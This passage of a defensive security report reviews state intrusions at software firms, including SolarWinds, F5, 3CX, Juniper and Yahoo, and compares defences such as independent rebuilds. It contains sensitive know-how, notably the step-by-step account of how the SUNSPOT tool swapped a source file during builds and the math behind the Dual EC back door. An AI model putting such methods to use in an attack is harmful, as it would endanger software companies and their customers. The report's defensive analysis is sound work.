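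### Does it matter if an intruder reads the code?

Microsoft argued in its December 2020 statement that the intruders' access to code had not put its services at risk, because it does not rely on keeping its code secret to protect its products and plans its defences on the assumption that attackers know the code. It concluded that "viewing source code isn't tied to elevation of risk".

This argument rests on a good principle that cryptographers have long held, that a system should stay secure when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. RSA's login fobs followed it, since only their seeds were secret. Much of the internet also runs on open-source software that any attacker can read. A company with thousands of engineers would be unwise to assume that its code will never leak.

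But the principle describes how engineers should design software, and real software contains mistakes. Storm-0558 exploited one in 2023. Microsoft's code library verified a token's signature but not whether the key was valid for that type of account. Developers at Exchange Online could have read the library, but they assumed it made both checks. An attacker with access to the code might have read it more carefully. There is no evidence that Storm-0558 learned of the flaw from stolen code, and Microsoft suspects trial and error. Even so, the case shows that a serious flaw can remain for years in code that a company's own staff are free to read.

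The comparison with open-source software is also imperfect, because independent researchers can read public code and report the flaws they find, whereas only employees can read inner-source code. An intruder who steals inner-source code can search it for flaws, but independent researchers still cannot read it and help the company find them.

Microsoft's argument also covers only the code itself, and repositories can contain passwords too. Microsoft had checked old versions of its code for live credentials, so it could be fairly confident that the intruder had not found any there. A company that had not checked would have to assume that the intruder had every password its programmers had ever left in the repositories. The argument is therefore a good reason to design products that stay secure even if their code is stolen, but it does not show that the theft adds no risk.

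### Microsoft, 2023–24

The intruders who downloaded Microsoft's code in 2020 came back three years later. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US government attributes it to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to BeyondMachines' *Microsoft confirms hackers breached their internal systems*, the attack began in November 2023 with a "password spray", in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts so that no single account receives enough wrong guesses to raise an alarm.

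ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* reports that the password spray gave the group an account in an old test tenant. A tenant is a customer's or team's own area of Microsoft's cloud, and this one was not used for production. From there the group reached highly sensitive corporate email accounts. An old test account has no obvious need to open the company's email, so Microsoft must have overlooked or failed to restrict some connection or permission between the two.

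Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and announced a week later that a state intruder had accessed its corporate email. On 8 March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the intruder, Midnight Blizzard, had also used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. The company gave similar information to the US securities regulator in an amended filing, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2024).

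The two announcements do not necessarily conflict. Microsoft wrote in March that it had seen the evidence "in recent weeks". The group may have entered the repositories before the January announcement without Microsoft noticing, or afterwards, with secrets it had already copied from the emails. Later entry would mean that the group could still get into internal systems after Microsoft had discovered it and begun its response. In either case, anyone who judged the extent of the breach by the January announcement would have underestimated it.

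#### Secrets in email

Midnight Blizzard was trying to use several types of secret contained in the stolen emails. Customers and Microsoft staff had emailed some of these secrets to each other. For example, a customer who needs help with a fault might send a support engineer a password, and both may forget about it once the fault is fixed. The message can then stay in a mailbox for years. Microsoft searched the stolen emails for such secrets and warned the customers concerned.

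Intruders can steal a password from the least protected place where someone has written it down. If an engineer emails a colleague the password to an internal system, anyone who can read either mailbox may be able to log in to that system. A firewall doesn't prevent this if the system accepts connections from the office network. Microsoft had checked its repositories for secrets in 2021, but the group found what it needed in mailboxes.

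Credentials that expire quickly or work only on a particular device reduce this danger. Microsoft's later effort to remove credentials that cross between environments addresses the same general weakness, but it is hard to finish because people can copy a secret into any document or message.

Midnight Blizzard used other methods besides the emails. Microsoft said that some parts of the attack, such as password sprays, were as much as ten times more frequent in February 2024 than in January. It also said the campaign was sustained and that the group might be using what it had stolen to choose its next targets.

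Microsoft did not identify the repositories or internal systems that Midnight Blizzard entered, so the outcomes are uncertain. The most likely label for the repositories is "no separation", because Microsoft generally lets its staff read code. The secrets count as "leaked out", because people had copied them into email. The other internal systems are "undetermined". The customer-facing systems that Microsoft hosts count as "held", because Microsoft found no evidence that the group had compromised them, although it was still investigating when it said so. The Cyber Safety Review Board's report does not provide an independent check, because this intrusion was outside the scope of its review.

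### F5, 2025–26

F5 sells BIG-IP, a product line that large organisations place between their applications and the internet to direct traffic and control access. *Threat Brief*, from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted more than 600,000 internet-exposed hosts behind BIG-IP. An attacker who finds a serious flaw in BIG-IP could get into many organisations. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reported that a senior US official warned of potentially "catastrophic" compromises.

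F5 discovered the intrusion on 9 August 2025 but did not disclose it until 15 October. The US Justice Department had decided in September that the company should delay disclosure, according to *F5 says hackers stole undisclosed BIG-IP flaws, source code* (2025). F5 blamed a state but did not name it. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that summarised the case, reported that investigators had attributed the intrusion to UNC5221, an espionage group based in China, and that the group had been inside F5 for over a year.

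The intruders had long-term access to the BIG-IP development environment and to a platform where engineers kept technical knowledge. They downloaded part of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 was still working on. They also took files about a small percentage of customers. Christopher Burger, F5's security chief, said in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that these files were mostly internal notes used for troubleshooting, new features and bug fixes.

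The information about unfixed flaws was probably more dangerous than the code. An attacker with the company's own notes can skip the work of finding a flaw in the code, which takes time and may not succeed. Microsoft's argument about secret code doesn't apply to these flaws, because customers depend on them staying secret until they have installed a fix. Engineers need the notes to write the fixes, so companies tend to keep the notes close to the code.

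#### What the intruders did not reach

The published findings on F5's other systems vary in strength, partly because different people checked different things.

| System | Reported finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-IP development environment | Intruders took code and information about flaws | F5's investigation |
| Engineering knowledge platform | Intruders took files, some with customer information | F5's investigation |
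| BIG-IP code and the systems that build and release it | No evidence of changes | F5, with reviews by NCC Group and IOActive |
| Customer database, finance, support and iHealth systems | No evidence of access | F5, and outside investigators according to Lowenstein Sandler |
| NGINX, Distributed Cloud Services and Silverline | Not compromised | F5's statement |

NCC Group and IOActive, two security firms that F5 hired, examined the BIG-IP source code and the systems that build the product. *F5 data breach* (2025) reported that the firms found no critical flaws and confirmed that nobody had tampered with the code. Their reviews support the claim that the intruders did not alter BIG-IP, but do not show whether the intruders entered the environments for F5's other products.

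Those environments may have escaped because F5 separated them well from BIG-IP. The intruders may also have had little interest in them, since BIG-IP protects the networks that a spy would most want to enter. NGINX, a widely used web server, is a particularly weak test because much of its code is already public. The finding is a little more impressive because the intruders had plenty of time to explore. But their long stay also makes evidence harder to find, and Burger qualified some of F5's findings as based on "available logs".

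Burger admitted that the company's controls had been "uneven". F5 later improved its patching, equipment inventory and monitoring, which suggests where it saw weaknesses. BeyondMachines noted that F5 had not disclosed how the breach began. Without that information, or a description of the barriers around the BIG-IP development environment, this report classes the outcome for the stolen code as "undetermined". It classes the environments for the other products as "held", with limited confidence.

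#### What happened in 2026

In October 2025 F5 said it knew of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or let an attacker run code remotely, and that it had seen no one exploit the flaws it had just disclosed. One of the disclosed flaws was in Access Policy Manager, the part of BIG-IP that controls users' access to applications. F5 initially thought attackers could only use this flaw to disrupt the system. In March 2026 it raised the flaw's severity score to 9.8 out of 10 after learning that attackers could use it to run code without logging in. By then attackers were exploiting it, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026).

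The fix F5 released in October worked, but the company did not say when the attacks began. Some customers may have been compromised before they installed it.

The stolen information may have helped these attackers. F5 disclosed the flaw and the breach on the same day, and Burger said that day's updates fixed high-severity flaws described in the stolen material. Dataminr, a threat intelligence company, links the flaw to UNC5221. But F5 did not connect the attacks to the breach in its advisory, according to Help Net Security.

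The attackers' methods don't settle the question either. They altered the tool that BIG-IP uses to check its own integrity, which suggests that they knew the product well, but they did not need the stolen code to learn this because anyone can buy a BIG-IP system and study it. They also failed to alter the copy of the tool on a second disk partition, so their changes disappeared when one customer upgraded and restarted from that partition.

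More attacks on the same part of BIG-IP followed in September. *Hackers deploy Linux rootkit on F5 BIG-IP APM devices* (Markovic, 2026) described attackers who installed a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence. The rootkit kept their remote-control tool in memory, where a file scan would not find it. On 22 September F5 disclosed another critical flaw that attackers were already exploiting. The flaw affects systems that issue access tokens to applications, according to *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026). Neither F5's vulnerability record nor the US cyber agency's listing identified the attackers or their victims.

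The September flaw affects two of the versions that F5 urged customers to install after the breach, and earlier ones. It was therefore already in the product when F5 disclosed the theft, and it remained after NCC Group and IOActive reported finding no critical flaws. The two firms may not have examined that part of the code, and nobody has shown that the intruders stole it. But intruders who keep a copy of stolen code can keep searching it for flaws long after a review has ended.

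## Build and release systems

### What an intruder gains by changing software

Intruders copied source code at Microsoft and F5, but investigators found no sign that they had changed any. An intruder who can change the software gains much more, because the company then delivers the intruder's code to its customers.

A software company's build system runs a compiler, which translates code from the source repository into a program that computers can run. The company then adds its digital signature and puts the program on a download or update server. Customers' computers check the signature before they install the program. A valid signature shows that the company signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but if an intruder changes the program before the company signs it, the signature will still be valid.

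Customers' other defences don't help much either. Their firewalls let updates through, and their security staff urge everyone to install them quickly. A single intrusion at a software company can therefore give an intruder access to thousands of other networks, including some the intruder could not have entered directly.

Where an intruder changes the code affects who might notice. A change in the repository goes into every later version of the product, but any programmer who reads that part of the code can see it. A change on the build server appears only in the finished program, which programmers rarely inspect.

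### SolarWinds, 2019–20

Malicious software reached Microsoft through its supplier SolarWinds, which makes the network management product Orion. In 2020 SolarWinds unknowingly sent customers versions of Orion that contained a back door, later named SUNBURST. SC Media's *SolarWinds shares more information on cyberattack impact, initial access vector* reported that officials attributed the attack to the SVR, the same Russian agency as in the 2023–24 intrusion at Microsoft.

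SolarWinds never established how the intruders first got in. *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, which the company wrote five months into its investigation, listed three likely methods: exploiting an unknown flaw in another firm's product, guessing passwords, and deceiving staff, for example by phishing. The company also found that the intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months before October 2019, whereas its first timeline had started in September 2019.

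How the intruders got from the office network to the build system is clearer. According to SolarWinds' *Findings From Our Ongoing Investigations* (2021), they used one compromised email account to get into the accounts of selected business and technical staff, then used stolen staff credentials to access the environment where the company developed Orion. SolarWinds described no barrier beyond those logins, but the intruders moved stolen files to a jump server, which administrators normally use to reach protected systems, so the company probably had some network separation.

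#### A tool that changed one file

SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021) reports that the October 2019 version of Orion appears to contain changes the intruders made to test whether they could insert code. Krebs on Security (2021) noted that SolarWinds sent this version to its customers. Nobody noticed the changes, and four months later the intruders installed a tool to insert a back door.

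The security company CrowdStrike, which SolarWinds had hired, took the tool apart. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, also from January 2021, explains how it worked on the build server:

1. Every second, it looked for running copies of MsBuild.exe, a Microsoft program that manages compilation.
2. When it found one, it read the program's memory to see whether the server was building Orion.
3. If so, it checked that one particular source file matched the version the intruders expected, saved a backup, and replaced the file with a copy that contained SUNBURST.
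4. The compiler processed the altered file as usual. When MsBuild.exe finished, the tool put the original file back.

The intruders took care to avoid a failed build, because developers would have investigated one. The check in the third step ensured that their version still fitted the rest of Orion. They suppressed compiler warnings about their own code, and they could stop the tool remotely while letting it finish its current work. Shutting it down halfway through might have left the altered file behind.

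SolarWinds' normal process then signed and distributed the altered program. The intruders removed their code from the build environment in June 2020, and SolarWinds learned of the attack only on 12 December, from the security company FireEye. Up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version. SolarWinds estimates that the intruders went on to hack fewer than 100 of them. It based this estimate on a sample of internet address lookups that showed which servers had contacted the intruders.

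#### Why checks on the repository missed it

SolarWinds found that the intruders had not modified its source code repository. Reviewing Orion's code there would not have revealed the back door, because the altered file existed only on the build server and only while a build was running. Signing came too late to help, since it certified whatever the build server produced.

A scholarly critique, *Better Call Saltzer & Schroeder* (2022), faults SolarWinds for signing code without reviewing or verifying it, and suggests that code review might have exposed the back door. It also claims that the intruders put their code in the repository, which contradicts the company's finding. If SolarWinds is right, ordinary code review would have missed the back door, and someone would have had to compare the finished program with the source to find it.

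SolarWinds identified two earlier customer support cases that may have involved SUNBURST. It had investigated one with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the cause.

The evidence for this account is better than in most cases. CrowdStrike and the accountancy firm KPMG examined the build environments in detail, along with old firewall and access logs. They looked for SUNBURST in more than 70 other SolarWinds products and did not find it. But SolarWinds reported that it and other researchers had seen these intruders disable or alter audit logs, so some of the intruders' activity may be missing from the record.

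SolarWinds's build system counts as "crossed", although "no separation" would fit better if staff logins were the only barrier. The signing key counts as "used in place", because the company's own process signed the back door and SolarWinds did not report that anyone had copied the key. The intruders also created and moved files that probably contained source code. SolarWinds could not determine their contents, so the outcome for the code is "undetermined".

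### CCleaner, 2017

CCleaner is a popular program for clearing unneeded files from a PC. Its developer was a small company called Piriform, and intruders were already inside Piriform's network when the antivirus firm Avast bought the company on 18 July 2017.

The attack began at five in the morning on 11 March, when a developer's computer was running but unattended. Avast's *Recent findings from CCleaner APT investigation* (2018) reports that the intruders connected through TeamViewer, a remote-access program. They logged in at the first attempt, so they already had the password. Avast could only guess that the developer had reused the password on another service that leaked it. The intruders' first two attempts to install malware failed because they lacked administrator rights, but the third worked.

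The following night the intruders used Microsoft's remote desktop service to reach a second unattended computer. After several quiet weeks they moved on to other computers, partly with passwords they had recorded as people typed. On 12 April they installed ShadowPad, a remote-control toolkit, on four Piriform computers, including a build server. They had compiled that copy eight days earlier, apparently for this attack.

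The first altered version of CCleaner appeared on 2 August, two weeks after the sale. About 2.27 million people downloaded it. The malware collected basic information about each computer, such as its name and installed software, which the intruders used to choose their real targets. They sent a second piece of malware to just 40 PCs at technology and telecommunications companies. Cisco's security research team, Talos, found that the altered program carried a valid Piriform signature. The team thought an outside attacker had probably got into the development or build environment, though it could not exclude an insider. Avast's later discovery of ShadowPad on the build server makes an insider much less likely.

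Avast described no barrier between Piriform's developers and its build server. The intruders seem to have reached the server with passwords and remote desktop, as they did the other office machines, so the best label is "no separation". The signing key was probably "used in place".

The intruders were only suspected of working for a state. Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018) names a Chinese hacking group, Axiom, as the likely culprit, partly because researchers believe Axiom created ShadowPad. The intruders also singled out a tiny number of technology firms from more than two million victims, which looks more like espionage than ordinary crime.

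### Juniper, 2012–15

Juniper Networks makes networking equipment, including NetScreen firewalls. Organisations used them to set up virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the firewalls' operating system. Juniper's customers included telecommunications companies and US military agencies, according to The Star's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation.

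The code in Juniper's firewalls created two back doors. One let an intruder log in remotely as an administrator, and the other let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic without accessing the device, according to an analysis by Checkoway and colleagues (abstract in Schneier on Security's *Details about Juniper's Firewall Backdoor*, 2016). CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help* reports that researchers dated the changes to 2012 and 2014. The earlier change therefore went unnoticed for about three years.

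#### A back door in one number

The decryption back door was hard to see because the intruders only had to replace one number. A VPN needs random numbers to create its encryption keys, and anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. ScreenOS used a generator called Dual EC, which relies on two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. It also keeps a secret internal number, s. At each step, the generator derives its output from the point sQ and the next value of s from the point sP.

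Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. The output therefore doesn't normally reveal the internal number. But someone who chooses Q can first pick a secret number e and arrange that P = eQ. They can then multiply the point behind any output by e:

e × (sQ) = s × (eQ) = sP

Cryptography Engineering's *On Juniper backdoor* (2015) explains that the generator's Q value is only 32 bytes long and that an attacker who has chosen it needs to see just 30 bytes of raw output. The attacker can then work out the generator's next internal number and every later output. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) cites a finding that NetScreen devices appeared to expose such output to anyone watching the connection.

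According to *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016), the attacker replaced Juniper's own value of Q with another. Both values look like random digits, so a programmer reading the code could notice the change only by comparing the code with an older copy or knowing the correct value.

#### Who was responsible

CyberScoop notes that nobody has publicly confirmed who broke into Juniper. Bloomberg blamed APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government, and said the group altered the algorithm in 2012 and returned in 2014 to add the other back door. According to a copy of the article on the BreachExchange mailing list, Bloomberg relied on two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document it reviewed. This is reasonable evidence for a suspected state intruder, but outsiders cannot check it.

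The US government may have helped create the weakness. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggest that the NSA promoted Dual EC because the agency could break it. Former employees told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to Juniper's use of the algorithm, and that some engineers had been uneasy about adding it. If these accounts are right, a suspected US back door made it easier for another state to add its own.

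Juniper's announcement did not explain how the intruders reached the code or what protected it. ImperialViolet inferred that they had subverted the source repository, which would explain how the change survived from one release to the next. Because this is only an inference, the outcome is "undetermined".

### 3CX, 2022–23

3CX makes software for business phone calls and has more than 600,000 customers. The intrusion began in 2022, when a 3CX employee installed X_TRADER, a financial trading program, on a personal computer. Intruders had added malware to the installer, which came from the website of the program's maker, Trading Technologies, and carried that company's valid signature. Trading Technologies had reportedly retired the program in 2020 but left it available for download, according to 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*.

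The malware gave the intruders full control of the computer, and Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, believes they used it to steal the employee's 3CX login. Two days after infecting the computer, they signed in to 3CX's corporate network through its VPN. They collected more credentials and moved between machines with a tool that relays network connections, which they had given the file name of Microsoft's antivirus program. They eventually reached both the Windows and macOS build environments and installed different malware in each.

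3CX's build servers also signed its software, according to Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*. An intruder who controlled one of them could alter the phone program and get a valid signature for it on the same server. In March 2023, 3CX discovered that it had been distributing altered versions. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* says that the attack affected only some customers' systems and that the intruders then concentrated on defence and cryptocurrency targets.

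Mandiant said it had never before seen one attack through altered software lead to another, as Krebs on Security (2023) reported. Trading Technologies objected to this description, and a spokesperson said in Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* that the company had never supplied software to 3CX. The objection is fair about the business relationship, but the employee's reason for installing the program made no difference to 3CX's security. Even a company that vets its suppliers carefully can be exposed to whatever its staff install at home, if a password stolen there works on the corporate network.

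Mandiant had high confidence that the group that breached 3CX was connected to North Korea, and Krebs on Security described it as state-sponsored. 3CX did not explain what separated its two build environments from the rest of its network. The intruders needed further credentials to reach them, so "crossed" is the most plausible label for both environments. The signing keys were probably "used in place", although intruders on a server that signs software may also be able to copy its key.

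### Two attacks reported in November 2026

In two more recent attacks, intruders reached the same kinds of system, but nobody has publicly tied either attack to a state. This report therefore uses them for comparison and doesn't count them as cases.

#### SAP

The German company SAP makes software that businesses and governments use for accounting, purchasing and personnel. On 26 November 2026, the magazine Der Spiegel reported that hackers had stolen SAP employees' login tokens and used them to copy and change source code on GitHub, a code-hosting service. Help Net Security's *SAP stays tight-lipped on breach of its GitHub environment* (2026) adds that, according to Der Spiegel's sources, the attackers may have used AI agents.

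SAP has confirmed much less. It acknowledged "suspicious activity" and said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' business data, but that statement does not cover source code. Antoniuk (2026) wrote in *Software giant SAP confirms cyber incident amid reports of source code breach* that it was still unclear whether the hackers had reached SAP's proprietary code. Jones (2026) reported in *SAP investigates suspected attack impacting source code* that SAP declined to discuss the root cause.

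SAP's reported response suggests that it took the risk of altered software seriously. The newspaper Handelsblatt said SAP had restricted access to GitHub, stopped its automated development processes and replaced the keys it uses to sign software. It also told developers to check their own program archives for suspicious patterns. Replacing the keys does not prove that anyone stole them, since a cautious company would replace them whenever it could not rule out theft. As of 30 November, it was unclear whether SAP had contained the intrusion or whether altered code had reached a released product. The outcome would therefore be "undetermined" even if investigators identified a state as the intruder.

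#### A software developer in Russia

In June 2025 a software company noticed accounts trying to connect to administrators' computers that they had no reason to use, and asked the Russian security company Kaspersky for help. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Supply chain attack* (2026), the intruders had entered through a server that accepted remote logins from the internet, using a service account protected only by a password. They then took control of almost everything, including the mail servers, backups, network equipment and security systems.

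Intruders at a software developer in Russia also reached its source repository and the server that signed its finished software, according to CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» раскрыла многомесячную кибератаку на разработчика ПО в России*, a Russian news report based on Kaspersky's statement. They could have inserted malicious code into the product, which organisations in several countries used. Kaspersky thinks they probably planned to do so and that the developer stopped the attack in time.

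The intruders tried to open several websites from the compromised server, but the developer's network blocked many sites and recorded the failed attempts. The intruders deleted the log, but Kaspersky recovered part of it. The sites they tried to open are a clue to their interests, and one held documentation for a tool that companies use to detect attacks through software components.

Kaspersky attributes the attack to BO Team, a group that usually steals data, cripples its victims' computers and boasts about it on Telegram. This time the group did not destroy data or boast of a theft, and it worked to keep its access. Such patience resembles a state's, but Kaspersky named no government, and activists could also be willing to wait for a chance to reach a software company's customers.

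After the developer shut the intruders out, they tried to return with phishing emails. A stolen key made the messages look like genuine company mail and got them past some of the defences. Staff caught the emails before anyone gave up a password. The developer still had to find and replace every stolen secret, including those unrelated to software releases.

### Defences against altered software

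#### Independent rebuilds

The most direct answer to the SolarWinds attack is to build the same code more than once, on systems that share no administrators or passwords, and compare the results. An intruder who alters one build produces a mismatch. The comparison is easiest when the build is reproducible, meaning that the same code and tools always produce exactly the same file. Many builds are not reproducible, because compilers include details such as the date or the name of a folder. Engineers have to remove these harmless differences first, or they will not know which mismatches matter.

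SolarWinds adopted a version of this defence after the attack. It began building its software in three separate environments, with different credentials and changing build systems, and comparing the results. An intruder would have to make the same change in all three. The 3CX breach suggests that a determined group might manage this, since the intruders there entered two build environments running different operating systems. Separate credentials are therefore as important as the number of builds.

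Rebuilding cannot detect a change in the source code. If the intruders at Juniper altered the repository, every untampered build would have contained the same back door and matched the others. Firms can defend against that attack by requiring a second person to approve each change and keeping the repository's history where an intruder cannot rewrite it. Comparing the repository with developers' older copies of the code can also reveal an unauthorised change.

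#### Short-lived build machines

A company can also create a fresh build machine from a clean template for each build and delete it afterwards. SUNSPOT restarted whenever the build server did, so it could remain there for months. On a machine that existed for only one build, the intruders would have had to break in again each time or find somewhere more permanent to put SUNSPOT.

When a company builds software on short-lived machines, the obvious target for intruders is the system that creates them. In the attack on the Russian developer, BO Team controlled both the virtual machines and Ansible, a tool that configures many computers automatically. Intruders with that much control could put malicious code into every new machine. Short-lived machines therefore shift the risk to a smaller number of systems, which the company must protect at least as well as it once protected the build server.

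| Case | Comparing independent builds | Deleting the machine after each build |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Would probably have exposed the change | Would have removed the tool unless the intruders also altered the template |
| CCleaner | Would probably have exposed the change | Would have removed ShadowPad from the build server, but not from developers' computers |
| Juniper | Would have missed a change in the repository | Would have made no difference to a change in the repository |
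| 3CX | Would have worked if the intruders had not reached the second build | Would have forced the intruders to break in repeatedly |

These are judgements about how each defence would have worked, since none of the companies is known to have had it in place at the time.

#### Separate approval for signing

Companies can keep the signing key away from the build server and require someone to approve each signature. This would have helped at 3CX, where the same servers built and signed the software. But at SolarWinds the altered program came from the usual server at the usual time, so an approver would have had no reason to refuse it. Approval helps only if the approver has something to check, such as a matching result from an independent build. Keeping the key in a hardware security module (HSM) has the same limit.

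Keeping signing keys out of code repositories also means a firm need not revoke them when an intruder copies the code. GitHub had to do so after a theft in December 2022. An unidentified intruder used a stolen access token to copy repositories that contained three certificates for signing GitHub's own applications, according to Computer Weekly's *GitHub warns Desktop, Atom users after code-signing certificates pinched* (2023). GitHub had encrypted the certificates and found no evidence that the intruder had decrypted or used them, but revoking them stopped several versions of its applications from working and forced some users to update. One of the three, an Apple certificate, would otherwise have remained valid until 2027.

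#### Evidence that the defences work

There is little direct evidence that these measures stop state intruders. SolarWinds described its new build process but gave no example of the process stopping an intruder. The strongest argument for independent builds is that they address the exact method the intruders used in 2020.

Avast's 2019 breach is the closest thing to a test. After the CCleaner attack, Avast had replaced all of Piriform's hardware and moved the build environment into its own network. Two years later an intruder got into that network through a temporary VPN profile, and Avast suspected CCleaner was again the target. TechRadar's *Insecure VPN profile allowed hackers to breach Avast antivirus network* reports that Avast halted CCleaner updates on 25 September, checked earlier releases, and sent users a newly signed version on 15 October. Avast also revoked the old certificate.

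Jaya Baloo, then Avast's head of information security, said in Dark Reading's *Avast Foils Another CCleaner Attack* (2019) that staff had examined everything released in the previous six months and found no malicious changes. The attack never got beyond its early stages, so Avast may have stopped it before the intruder could test the new build environment. The company had also decided to re-sign and replace the software, which meant three weeks without updates but protected customers in case the search had missed something.

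## Live production systems and customer data

### Why intruders target the running service

An intruder who alters a company's software has to wait for customers to install it, while a change to the running service takes effect at once. The service also often holds what the intruder wants, such as customers' email or money.

A running service is harder to isolate than a key store or a build server, because customers and engineers need access to it at any hour. Its data rarely stays in one place, because companies copy it to backups and other data centres in case a disk or a building fails. In 2023 Storm-0558 read government mailboxes without entering Microsoft's production environment as an administrator, because Microsoft's systems accepted its forged tokens as ordinary users' logins. Other state intruders got inside the service or took its data as it moved between data centres.

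### Google and Yahoo data-centre links, reported in 2013

Google and Yahoo kept customers' data in heavily protected buildings. Google's had round-the-clock guards, heat-sensitive cameras and biometric identity checks, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal. But both companies constantly copied data between buildings, and Yahoo sometimes sent entire email archives. The companies sent the copies over fibre-optic cables they had bought or leased for their own use, so they had reason to think nobody else could read the traffic.

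The NSA and GCHQ copied customer data from the cables between Google's data centers in a joint project called MUSCULAR, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked. One NSA slide included a sketch of the point where the public internet met Google's internal network, with a handwritten note that encryption was "added and removed here!" Google encrypted customers' connections up to that point, but not the traffic behind it.

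GCHQ put the copied traffic into a store that could hold three to five days' worth. NSA tools then decoded the two companies' special internal formats, and filters picked out what the agency wanted. The NSA could supply 100,000 search terms. In the 30 days before 9 January 2013, its collectors sent 181,280,466 records to headquarters, ranging from details of who had emailed whom to the contents of messages.

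This method avoided corporate IT, so the agencies did not need to deceive an employee or take over an administrator's account. Copying the signal in a cable also adds nothing to a company's outgoing traffic, so it would not have set off an alarm for unusually large downloads.

Barton Gellman, one of the reporters, told PBS NewsHour that he did not know where the tap was or exactly how it worked. His evidence was the agencies' own documents, which described data in formats that existed only on the companies' private networks. The NSA's director denied that the agency had tapped the companies' servers or databases, but the report concerned the links between data centres. Google initially said it was unaware of any interception. In a statement quoted by IEEE Spectrum, it said it was "outraged" that the government seemed to have taken data from its "private fiber networks".

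In 2012 Google approved a plan to encrypt these links, and it sped up the work in June 2013, according to The Japan Times (2013). By November its security engineers were saying publicly that the traffic was encrypted, as Techdirt's *Pissed Off Google Security Guys Issue FU To NSA* reported. Yahoo had not announced a similar plan when the Post published its investigation. Encrypted traffic can't be read without the keys, so an agency that copied it would have to steal the keys or break into a server at one end. Any company, including an AI developer, that runs a service across several sites has such links to protect.

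The customer data leaked out because the companies routinely sent it outside the guarded buildings and the agencies copied it on the way.

### Yahoo, 2014–16

Soon afterwards Yahoo had a different state intruder, this time inside its network. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2017 indictment, *United States of America v. Dmitry Dokuchaev*, charged two officers of the FSB, a Russian security service, and two criminal hackers they allegedly directed. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, was living in Russia and was on the FBI's most-wanted list. The FSB allegedly put him to work instead of arresting him. An indictment contains only allegations, but this one is unusually detailed.

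After the intruders got into Yahoo's network in early 2014, Belan looked for two systems. The user database held names, phone numbers, recovery email addresses and answers to security questions. Yahoo staff used the other system, the Account Management Tool, to view and edit those records. The intruders were using the tool by October. In November and December, Belan copied at least part of a backup of the database to a computer he controlled. The theft exposed information about more than 500 million accounts.

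#### Forged login cookies

Yahoo's login cookies kept users signed in, so anyone who forged one could open an account without the password. The 2009 Aurora intruders had searched other companies for the keys to such cookies.

The Yahoo intruders needed a nonce, a secret value specific to each account, to make a cookie on their own computers. The stolen backup contained the nonces. They also loaded programs onto Yahoo's network to make cookies there.

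Yahoo generated a new nonce whenever a user changed their password. Cookies made outside Yahoo therefore failed for users who had changed their passwords since the theft but worked for everyone else, which helped investigators work out that the cookies depended on the stolen backup. Yahoo could have made the stolen nonces useless by forcing every user to choose a new password, but it would still have had to find the programs making cookies inside its network.

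The stolen database made the account tool more useful because the tool had no text search, while the intruders could search their copy of the database. To target a company, they looked for users whose recovery email address was at that company, since those users probably worked there. They could then use the tool and forged cookies to get into those users' accounts.

They also used the tool to find accounts at other providers. On 9 October 2014 they looked up the chief executive of a metals company and found a Gmail recovery address. They replaced it with an address controlled by Dmitry Dokuchaev, one of the FSB officers, and changed the password. The next day Dokuchaev asked the second hacker, Karim Baratov, to break into the Gmail account. Baratov generally charged about $100 for each account he broke into.

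#### Accounts exposed and accounts opened

The intruders used forged cookies to read the contents of more than 6,500 accounts, or about one in every 77,000 of those exposed. Their targets included Russian journalists, US officials and staff at other internet companies.

Belan also opened more than 30 million accounts to steal users' contacts for a spam scheme, making tens of thousands of cookies at a time. Yahoo estimated the number of accounts at about 32 million, according to iTnews' *Yahoo breach indictment shows Kremlin, hackers working hand-in-hand*. He altered some of Yahoo's search servers to send people looking for erectile dysfunction drugs to an online pharmacy that paid him commission. This was far less discreet than espionage usually is, yet the intrusion lasted until at least September 2016, perhaps partly because Belan had installed a program to remove traces from Yahoo's logs.

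Prosecutors did not describe how the intruders first got in, any barrier between Yahoo's office network and its user data, or where Yahoo kept the backup. The outcome for the database is therefore "undetermined", although "leaked out" would fit if the backup was on a less protected server. The account tool and the cookie system count as "used in place". The intruders are also charged with stealing the source code for making cookies, which is classed as "undetermined".

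### JumpCloud, 2023

JumpCloud sells a service that companies use to manage their employees' accounts and computers. More than 200,000 organisations relied on it in 2023. Managed computers carry out commands from JumpCloud, so an intruder who can issue those commands can run software on customers' machines.

North Korean intruders did this in June 2023. Bob Phan, JumpCloud's head of information security, described the attack in the company's final report (Phan (2023), *[Security Update] June 20 Incident Details and Remediation*):

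1. On 20 June the intruders tricked a software engineer into downloading malicious code onto a company computer, which gave them a developer's access.
2. On 22 June they used that access to reach the container orchestration system, which starts and manages the programs on JumpCloud's servers. They set up programs there to run later.
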